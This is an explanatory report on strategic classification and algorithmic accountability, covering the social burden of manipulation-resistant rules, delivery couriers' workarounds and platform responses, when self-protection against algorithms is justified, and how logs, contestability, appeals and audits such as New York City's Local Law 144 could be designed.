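Research on strategic classification had mostly measured success by the operator's accuracy. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, added a measure of what the rule costs applicants. The social burden is the average of the lowest cost that each qualified person would have to pay to be accepted, whether or not they decide to pay it:

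B₊(f) = average over qualified people of [ min c(x, x′) such that f(x′) = 1 ]

Suppose two groups each have five qualified people, with scores of 50, 52, 55, 58 and 65. Each extra point is twice as hard to gain for people in the second group.

| Pass mark | Social burden at 1 per point | Social burden at 2 per point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

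Milli and colleagues proved that, under a broad class of assumptions about how hard it is for people to change, an operator that becomes more accurate by raising its bar against manipulation also increases the social burden. If change is harder for one group, the gap between the groups also widens.

A group can be at a disadvantage even when everyone needs the same effort to raise their score by a point. If an employer treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness, careful applicants who aren't native speakers will start with lower scores than equally careful native speakers. They then need to gain more points to pass each time the employer raises the passing score.

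Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each extra point, raising the pass mark widened the gap in social burden. The scores were real, but the cost of improving them was assumed, so the study can't show how much a stricter lender burdens borrowers in practice.

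The model also treats every change as manipulation. A child who reads the books may do better at school, and a borrower who pays off a debt may become a safer customer, so some of what the model counts as a burden could be worthwhile.

An operator can compromise between ignoring manipulation and stopping as much of it as possible. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. A very strict rule would turn away people who need help and can't easily prove it, while a lax one would waste scarce supplies on false claims, so a rule in between makes sense. In the numerical example, a pass mark of 55 would let in some unqualified people but cut the burden on applicants by more than two thirds. A company that cares only about accuracy has no reason to make this compromise, because it doesn't bear that burden.

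### What delivery platforms changed

In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) studied whether workers who resist an algorithm end up strengthening it. Between July 2023 and April 2024, they conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

Couriers at one platform had learned that the fee for an order rises if they keep rejecting it. The company responded by capping the fee at £45 and telling the customer that no courier is available after 15 minutes of rejections. The time limit probably matters more than the cap for ordinary orders, because when James Farrar kept refusing a Deliveroo order for 90 minutes, the fee never came near £45.

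Some couriers also marked food as delivered when they had never handed it over. The same platform introduced a two-digit code that couriers must get at the handover and enter in the app. One manager said this cut the rate of such cases from about 2% to about 0.2%.

Platforms added face checks to catch couriers who rented or swapped accounts, and updated their apps to stop couriers from faking their GPS location. One manager said the company first tells a courier that it has noticed the behaviour, then gives a warning, then blocks the account temporarily, and finally blocks it permanently.

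These measures also subject couriers who have done nothing wrong to face checks and closer tracking. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers who exploit loopholes are in effect testing the software for free, because the company finds each gap and closes it.

The argument is convincing for the fee ceiling and the location checks, where managers described both the trick and the response. It is harder to say whether couriers as a group ended up worse off, because Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed only managers, whose companies keep their procedures confidential, and didn't compare couriers' pay before and after the changes. Some of the new checks may also help honest couriers. A handover code, for instance, could protect a courier falsely accused of stealing a meal.

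### What managers tolerated

Platforms didn't try to stop all fraud. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 people at the company knew about a lot of fraud, but "nobody cared about it" because the business was growing. Another thought a healthy business would have a fraud rate below 1%, which implies tolerating some. Even after companies set up anti-fraud teams, those teams could clash with the heads of national markets, who wanted growth.

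Managers also struggled to notice what couriers were doing. They often found a trick by luck, and one manager said it was hard to see a problem within a week or two. Sometimes they noticed only when couriers across a whole market had copied a trick and it showed up in the company's figures. So the more people a covert method helps, the sooner the operator is likely to find it.

Strikes are public, so platforms prepared for them in other ways. Some automatically reduced the number of restaurants that customers could order from, so that fewer meals would go undelivered. At least one stopped releasing new software during strikes, because if the app broke down, newspapers might report that riders had brought it down.

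The strikes could cost the company little money. One manager put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at "13k" and called it "peanuts". But managers worried about their company's reputation, and some described talks with couriers or unions. One pointed out that no automated system can fix a strike, because couriers have decided to stop working for a reason.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that open collective action may be more likely to lead to talks and concessions, while covert tricks tend to bring restrictions that affect everyone. That seems plausible, but managers have a reason to portray their companies as willing to talk. The study also doesn't show what couriers gained from the talks.

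How a company classifies an action may matter as much as what workers do. Dasgupta and colleagues list triggering a surge in fees as gaming, and collectively rejecting orders as industrial action. Couriers who refuse low-paying orders together could be doing both. The company may treat a quiet refusal as a loophole and cap the fee, but if the couriers announce the refusal and make a demand, it may treat it as a dispute and negotiate.

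### Is self-protection just gaming the system?

Operators may well call all of this gaming, but the word covers very different things. Hardt and colleagues define it as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. That could include a job applicant who has learned which CV layout the software reads best. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which people game a system when they appear more eligible for a benefit than they are. This excludes people who actually improve their eligibility and people who correct a system's mistake.

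Operators have a stake in their own rules, so those rules can't settle which tactics are legitimate. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises research by Malte Ziewitz on search engines, which publish guidelines on good and bad ways to raise a website's ranking. The guidelines help keep search results fair, but also help keep the search engine profitable. Ziewitz argues that dividing users into good ones and bad ones who game the system is too simple, because anyone a system ranks has to think about how they appear to it.

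The case for self-protection is strongest when people have no other remedy. Helen Nissenbaum, one of AdNauseam's creators, made this argument in a talk that Ethan Zuckerman wrote up on his blog. She drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer to say that people are tyrannised to the extent that others can control them through arbitrary decisions. People who can't resist from within such a system may be justified in protecting themselves.

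Many methods don't involve lying, either. A fan who adds a song to a playlist has actually added it, and a courier who declines a $3 order doesn't want it. The photographer who alters a picture to get the right tag does trick the classifier, but this makes the tag more accurate.

Self-protection can benefit people outside the group. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses game theory to study users who deliberately interact with posts they think a platform is suppressing. In its mathematical model, these users can improve recommendations and overall welfare if a minority's tastes differ enough from the mainstream's. The benefit is possible in theory, but the paper doesn't show that any real campaign has achieved it.

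### Objections that carry weight

Some methods clearly involve deception. In *Obfuscation*, Nissenbaum and Finn Brunton discuss four objections to hiding behind false or misleading data: it is dishonest, wastes resources, free-rides on other people, and pollutes data that others use. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that they concede that obfuscation is lying. The reviewer thinks they overstate the need for it and understate its drawbacks, but agrees that it gives people with little visible power a way to resist.

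These protections may harm other people. Slowing one town's streets can send traffic through the next town, and the borrowers' plan to retrain a bank's model also led it to approve more people who couldn't repay. Kulynych and colleagues warn that the bank could do further harm by trying to counter the plan. For example, if it raised the score needed for a loan, borrowers who had never heard of the plan would have to do more to qualify.

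Powerful organisations can use similar methods. The US government uses a public formula to pay some health insurers according to the diagnoses they report for their members. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) describes how insurers can report diagnoses in ways that raise their payments, a practice called "upcoding". An insurer might say it is only protecting itself from an unfair formula. A principle that excuses anyone who feels badly treated by an algorithm would excuse the insurer too.

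Operators therefore have legitimate reasons to defend their systems, but a defence can block honest corrections along with abuse. Bhange and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether defences against altered images do more to stop people from correcting mistakes or from causing them.

### Protection for those who can afford it

Self-protection can also widen existing inequalities. Milli and colleagues point out that wealthy people can buy followers to look influential on social media, while others have to attract them one by one. Access to information is also unequal. Many high-achieving students from poor families don't apply to selective American colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them, apparently because they know less about their options.

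*Privacy's Trust Gap* (Richards and Hartzog, 2017) describes another kind of digital divide. Some people lack technology, but most people also have far less power than the companies and governments that control it. If people have to protect themselves, the digital world becomes a large game of hide and seek in which most of them have few options.

The inequality may grow as each side responds to the other. Kulynych and colleagues expect that if several groups compete to influence the same system, those with the most knowledge and resources will use the most effective tools. People with less power, who may need protection most, could then lose what influence they had. Sharing tools, such as the patterns that correct a photo site's tags, helps somewhat, but people still have to learn that they exist.

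### Telling self-defence from abuse

No single test separates fair self-protection from cheating, but four questions cover most of what is at stake:

- Is the information true, or does the change at least lead to a more accurate decision?
- Do the people affected have another remedy that would work in time?
- Who pays for the protection, and can they afford it better than the people it protects?
- Would the method still be acceptable if everyone in the same position used it, including people with more money and skill?

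Couriers who openly refuse any order that pays less than it costs them to deliver aren't deceiving anyone, because they really won't work at that price. Where they have no union or right to bargain, they may have no other way to raise their pay. The company bears some of the harm, but customers may wait longer and restaurants may lose orders. Refusing doesn't require money or technical skill, and it works better when more couriers join. It seems justified, although less so if the couriers could negotiate and chose not to.

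Now suppose one of those couriers fakes a GPS location outside a busy restaurant to get more orders. The courier's pay is just as low and the alternatives just as poor, but the information is false. Another courier who is actually waiting there loses the order, and the food takes longer to arrive. If every courier did the same, nobody would gain an advantage, and the app could no longer identify nearby couriers. A manager whom Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed complained that this trick "creates a bad atmosphere for other riders". That complaint seems fair, even though it comes from the company's side.

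Faking a location would still be a lie, but it would be much easier to defend if a courier did it only after finishing work, to stop the company from tracking them at home. No other courier would lose an order, and no customer would wait longer for a meal.

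## What should builders and auditors do differently?

A company that catches couriers faking their locations to appear outside a busy restaurant can block their accounts. It can also find out why so many of them think that is the only place to get a decent order. The cause might be a flaw in how the app assigns orders, which blocking accounts won't fix.

Each way of pushing back against an optimized system contradicts an assumption its builders made. The table pairs each assumption with a requirement to replace it and a test an auditor could run. Researchers already run some of these tests, such as comparing workers' records with a company's, but others are only proposals.

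| Route | Old assumption | New requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | People see only their own case | Keep records that can settle a pooled comparison | Match volunteers' records to the operator's |
| Moment-of-use tools | People who alter inputs are cheating | Treat heavy use by one group as a sign of poor service | Compare error rates on unaltered inputs |
| Coordinated data | Odd data is noise or an attack | Separate protest from attack before filtering | Count whom the filter removes |
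| Withheld data | Missing people resemble the rest | Estimate who is missing | Survey people who opted out |
| Worker refusals | Refusing is the worker's fault | Read refusals as information about pay | Compare refusals with pay after costs |
| Non-users | Only customers' costs count | Count costs to people without accounts | Measure conditions where the effects land |
| Rights and lawsuits | Decisions are final and every customer's set-up is the same | Make decisions explainable, reversible and separable by customer | Reproduce an old decision, then reverse it |

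### Records that can settle an argument

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, used to let stores test different prices on different shoppers. Shoppers couldn't see each other's prices until Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups compared them. Nearly three quarters of the items had more than one price, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, DC, ranged in price from $3.99 to $4.79, a difference of 20%.

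Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and didn't use shoppers' income or history. A good log would make this claim easy to check by recording the time, the shop, the experiment and the shopper's assigned group for each price. If the assignment was random, shoppers from rich and poor areas should be in the high-price group at about the same rate.

A log of decisions about people needs to include the inputs, the result and the software version that produced it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes that operators keep such logs for three years and that missing evidence count against the operator. Without the second rule, operators with something to hide would benefit from keeping no logs.

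### Workarounds that point to poor service

When a photo site finds that users are adding a pattern to their uploads to change the tags, it should check how accurately it tags unaltered pictures before blocking the pattern. For example, the pattern might appear in 6% of one group's uploads and 0.5% of everyone else's. If the site mistags 30% of that group's unaltered pictures and 10% of other people's, the users have found a fault. If the error rates are the same, the site has more reason to suspect abuse.

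Blocking first can leave the group worse off. When Bhange and colleagues defended a classifier with random noise, the group's correction barely returned accuracy for the worst-served CIFAR-10 classes to its level with no defence and no correction. Users would be doing extra work to get the same poor service as before.

Heavy use of a service doesn't show that people are happy with it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that clicks and viewing time mostly capture quick reactions, and wants researchers to measure what people do separately from what they prefer on reflection and what they value. The argument is theoretical, but the practical advice is sound. A courier who keeps the app open for twelve hours a day may like the work or may not earn enough in eight. An auditor has to ask the courier to find out which.

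### Whom a filter removes, and who is missing already

Filters for suspicious data can remove more honest people than fakes. Imagine a freelancing site with 100,000 profiles, 500 of them fake. Its filter catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly removes 1% of the honest profiles. It therefore removes 450 fakes and 995 honest profiles, so more than two thirds of the profiles it removes are honest.

The 1% average can also hide a large difference between groups. If 5,000 of the honest freelancers write in a second language and the filter removes 500 of their profiles, that group's removal rate is 10%, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else.

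To distinguish protest from attack, the operator could check whether the flagged records are true and whether they come from separate people. A thousand fans who each add a song to their own playlist pass both tests, but a company that runs a thousand accounts fails the second. The freelancers who all list database administration as a skill pass only if they can do the work. The operator can also train the model with and without the flagged data and compare who gets worse service, though this takes more computing time than deleting the data.

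Other people are missing because they withheld their data or never had a chance to supply any. Suppose people under 30 make up half of a delivery service's customers but only a fifth of those who share data. Customers under 30 wait 9 minutes on average, and older customers wait 5. The shared data give an average of 5.8 minutes, but weighting each age group by its share of all customers gives 7.

Even 7 may be too low. The correction assumes that young people who share their data wait as long as those who don't, but people may have opted out because the service was bad. An outside body could survey a small sample of those who opted out. The operator shouldn't try to reconstruct the data they withheld, since that would defeat the purpose of opting out.

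### Refusals and costs outside the app

Some companies restrict the accounts of workers who turn down too many jobs. When many couriers refuse the same kind of order, the problem is more likely to be the pay. Penalizing refusals hides that problem, because couriers start accepting orders that lose them money and the company's acceptance figures improve.

Overdorf and colleagues point out that operators learn by experimenting, and that users and their surroundings bear the risk of those experiments. For example, a routing company can collect useful data by testing a new shortcut for a week, but residents along the route have to live with the extra traffic.

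A builder can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which people's harms would stop the trial. For a routing app, that means counting cars on side streets as well as timing drivers' trips, and giving residents a way to complain without an account. The auditor should measure traffic on the streets, because the app's data cover only the cars that use it.

### Decisions that someone can reopen

Workday is defending itself against a group lawsuit partly by arguing that its customers configure its software in many different ways. If a vendor kept each customer's settings and results separately, both the vendor and the people suing it could test that argument. Employers may start to demand such records too. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying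 that they used an automated tool.

Reversing a decision means undoing its effects as well as changing the record. If an app wrongly closes a driver's account, it may need to restore the driver's rating, pay for the lost days and correct whatever it told other companies. An auditor can pick an account closed last year, ask the operator to reproduce the decision with the software and data from that day, and then check that any correction reaches every place it should.

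Researchers call the broader idea contestability by design. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that the means to contest a decision must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, people and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention", a phrase of Almada's quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021). Almada also warned that people may lack the information to use such a right, and that the human who intervenes may bring new biases.

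*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics and found that most treated contesting a decision as appealing it after it was made.

In the example of the app that closes any account rated below 4.6, a driver who can only appeal loses the account and then asks for it back. Contestability by design would start before launch, when drivers could warn that passengers blame them for traffic. The finished app would show drivers which ratings count and let them dispute one before losing the account. It would keep the account open during the dispute unless there was a safety risk.

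Drivers could also appeal as a group. A reviewer who saw 40 cases together might notice that all the drivers had foreign accents, and the company would then have to reconsider the rule as well as the 40 decisions.

Stewart would also let people test the system themselves. They could then choose which changes to try, instead of relying on the ones the operator chose to mention in an explanation. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When the applicant changes the graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. That wouldn't prove discrimination, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

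The test must use the version of the model that made the decision, which is another reason to keep old versions. Applicants would see only scores, so the company wouldn't have to reveal its code.

Nobody knows yet how well these measures work in practice. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have tested little of what they know about contestable AI with the people who would have to build it.

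### Do appeals and outside reports lead to fixes?

Appeals can succeed often, as they did for four out of five drivers who qualified for union help in Washington State. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals by sellers on an online marketplace, 19 of which succeeded, though the sample is too small to give a general success rate. The successful appeals took 4.9 investigative steps on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. A reviewer who has time for only two steps will probably leave many mistakes in place.

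Appeals can't help people who never make them. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system makes few mistakes.

In court, access to evidence seems to matter more than a good explanation. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 19 countries. In the cases that had ended, people with some evidence of how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. All four people who had received detailed explanations but no such evidence lost.

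The gap is too large to take at face value. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may allow more access in cases that already look strong, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also counted people as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases were more likely to be in the "evidence" group. A $50,000 settlement counted as a success even if the system stayed the same.

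Reports from outsiders have a better record in computer security, where researchers have spent three decades working out how to tell companies about flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a similar system for AI, cites studies showing that such reports improve security and greatly speed up repairs. It also discusses flaws that affect several AI systems at once. If one employer learns that a vendor's hiring tool is faulty, its report needs to reach both the vendor and the vendor's other customers.

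The comparison with security is limited because a security hole threatens the company too, whereas a pay formula that shortchanges couriers may save it money. A private report of a harm that benefits the company probably needs backing from publicity or a regulator.

*AI auditing* (2024), a review of audit research, found that the academic audits that brought the most visible changes tended to name their target publicly and attract journalists, activists and regulators. For example, Microsoft withdrew a collection of celebrity faces after a Financial Times investigation.

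In a more recent case, Instacart voluntarily ended its price tests in December 2025, soon after the groups published their comparison. But Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) shows that the company also faced a federal investigation and pressure from Congress, so the publicity may not have been the only cause.

### What New York City's audit law requires

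Governments have begun to require audits instead of waiting for outsiders to run them. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

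The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it wouldn't have tested the age discrimination claim that 15,000 people have joined against Workday. It is also of little use to a rejected candidate, because an average for all women doesn't explain one woman's score.

Employers can easily fall outside New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that says it weighs the score equally with an interview may not need an audit.

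Enforcement has been the bigger problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system for enforcing the law "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

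The agency had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. This leaves a serious gap, because if three quarters of complaints never reach DCWP, it can learn very little from the number that do. Candidates also need the employer's notice to know that a tool screened them, and an employer that ignores the law may not send one.

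The fines are modest for a large company. An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of unlawfully using one tool would cost at most $44,000 ($500 + 29 × $1,500).

Local Law 144 protects people who apply for a job, but not non-users, such as people who never see the advert because software hid it from them. Outside hiring, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up audit of city agencies' own AI systems found the city still had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about them.

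European law comes closer. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the yearly independent audits that Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. These audits cover all of a platform's duties under the Act, including its duty to assess risks to elections, public health and public security. Those risks can affect people who have no account. Google Maps is covered, but traffic on a side street isn't on the Act's list of risks, so a resident would struggle to get an auditor to look at it.

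### An audit of delivery pay from start to finish

Imagine that a city orders an audit of a delivery company with 2,000 couriers. The city chooses the auditor, and the company pays.

The auditor starts by meeting couriers, restaurants, customers and people who live near busy kitchens. With their advice, the city sets the pass marks before anyone sees the data, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It settles on three:

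- No first offer may be lower than the cost of making the trip.
- At least nine in ten couriers must earn the local minimum wage for every hour they are online, after costs.
- No more than 2% of account closures may be mistakes.

Next, the auditor asks the company for a year of records, which must include the offers couriers refused, the time they spent waiting, what customers paid, and the version of the pay software used for each offer. A hundred couriers also donate their own histories. If the company's log leaves out refused offers or shortens waiting times, it won't match the couriers' histories.

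The auditor can then calculate pay. One courier was online for 40 hours in a week, 25 of them on deliveries. The courier made 50 deliveries at $6 each and drove 150 miles at 60 cents a mile.

| Method | Calculation | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time only, before costs | $300 ÷ 25 | $12.00 |
| All time online, before costs | $300 ÷ 40 | $7.50 |
| All time online, after costs | ($300 − $90) ÷ 40 | $5.25 |

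The city's pass mark uses the last figure. The auditor repeats the calculation for every courier, because an average could hide a group that earns far less than the rest.

Refusals help to explain why pay is low. Suppose every order starts at $4, whatever the distance.

| Trip | Left after costs | Couriers who refuse the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | $2.80 | 10% |
| 4 miles | $1.60 | 40% |
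| 6 miles | $0.40 | 75% |

Couriers seem to be refusing offers because the formula ignores distance. If they were part of a campaign like #DeclineNow, they would refuse every $4 offer, including those for short trips. But they might also be refusing long trips because those trips end in places with no restaurants, and the records alone aren't enough to rule that out.

A trial could show how much distance contributes to refusals of long trips. The company adds 50 cents for every mile beyond the second, so a six-mile trip starts at $6. It uses the new formula in randomly chosen areas on randomly chosen days. Choosing individual couriers at random would work less well, because couriers in the same area compete for the same orders and one courier's raise would affect another's work. No offer falls below the old rate, so couriers don't bear the cost of the trial. If refusals of long trips drop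 sharply, distance was a large part of the problem.

The auditor draws 200 account closures at random, including those that nobody appealed, and has independent reviewers check each one. If they find 30 mistakes, the error rate is 15%, give or take about five percentage points, and the company has clearly missed the 2% target.

The auditor also counts scooters, blocked pavements and near misses outside ten busy kitchens and on ten similar streets without a busy kitchen. This is the only part of the plan that covers non-users, and the company's records would add almost nothing to it. If bonuses for fast delivery coincide with more near misses, the city has a reason to set a fourth pass mark.

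Finally, the auditor publishes the results and the company gets three months to fix what failed. The auditor then repeats the pay calculation on new data without telling the company in advance which weeks it will use. The retest has to measure hourly pay, not just the new fee for long trips, because the company could raise that fee and cut its bonuses by the same amount.

### Cost and abuse

Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, points out that human review may be too much work at this scale. The workload depends on how many people appeal. If a company makes a million decisions a year and people appeal 2% of them, it has 20,000 appeals to review. At half an hour each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. A large platform can afford this, but a small firm might need to share reviewers with others. Adding staff also isn't enough by itself, a warning the EU's data protection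 supervisor gives about human oversight in general (EDPS, 2025).

Detailed logs can also be misused. Three years of couriers' movements would help an auditor, but also a thief or a manager looking for union organisers. The company can limit the danger by storing names separately and deleting the exact route of each order while keeping its distance and waiting time.

Operators also worry that people will use explanations and test pages to cheat. Stewart proposes limiting each person to 50 queries, too few to map the whole rule, and allowing them only after an unfavourable decision. Stewart also notes that American fair-housing groups have sent matched testers to landlords since 1968.

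A limit of 50 queries per applicant is less secure than it sounds, because ten rejected applicants could pool theirs to get 500, the size of the smallest pool that helped users in Bhange and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used an image classifier rather than a hiring system, and the group saw a probability for every label, but the result suggests that an operator should watch for pooling. For fraud detection, where a leaked rule could do the most damage, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. That seems better than closing the test page to everyone or hardening the rule until honest applicants bear a heavier social burden.

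An operator could also cheat by programming its test page to ignore names and graduation years while the live system still used them, much as some carmakers' engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. Stewart recommends unannounced checks, and penalties for operators that treat test queries differently. An auditor could send matched applications through the live system and compare their scores with those from the test page.
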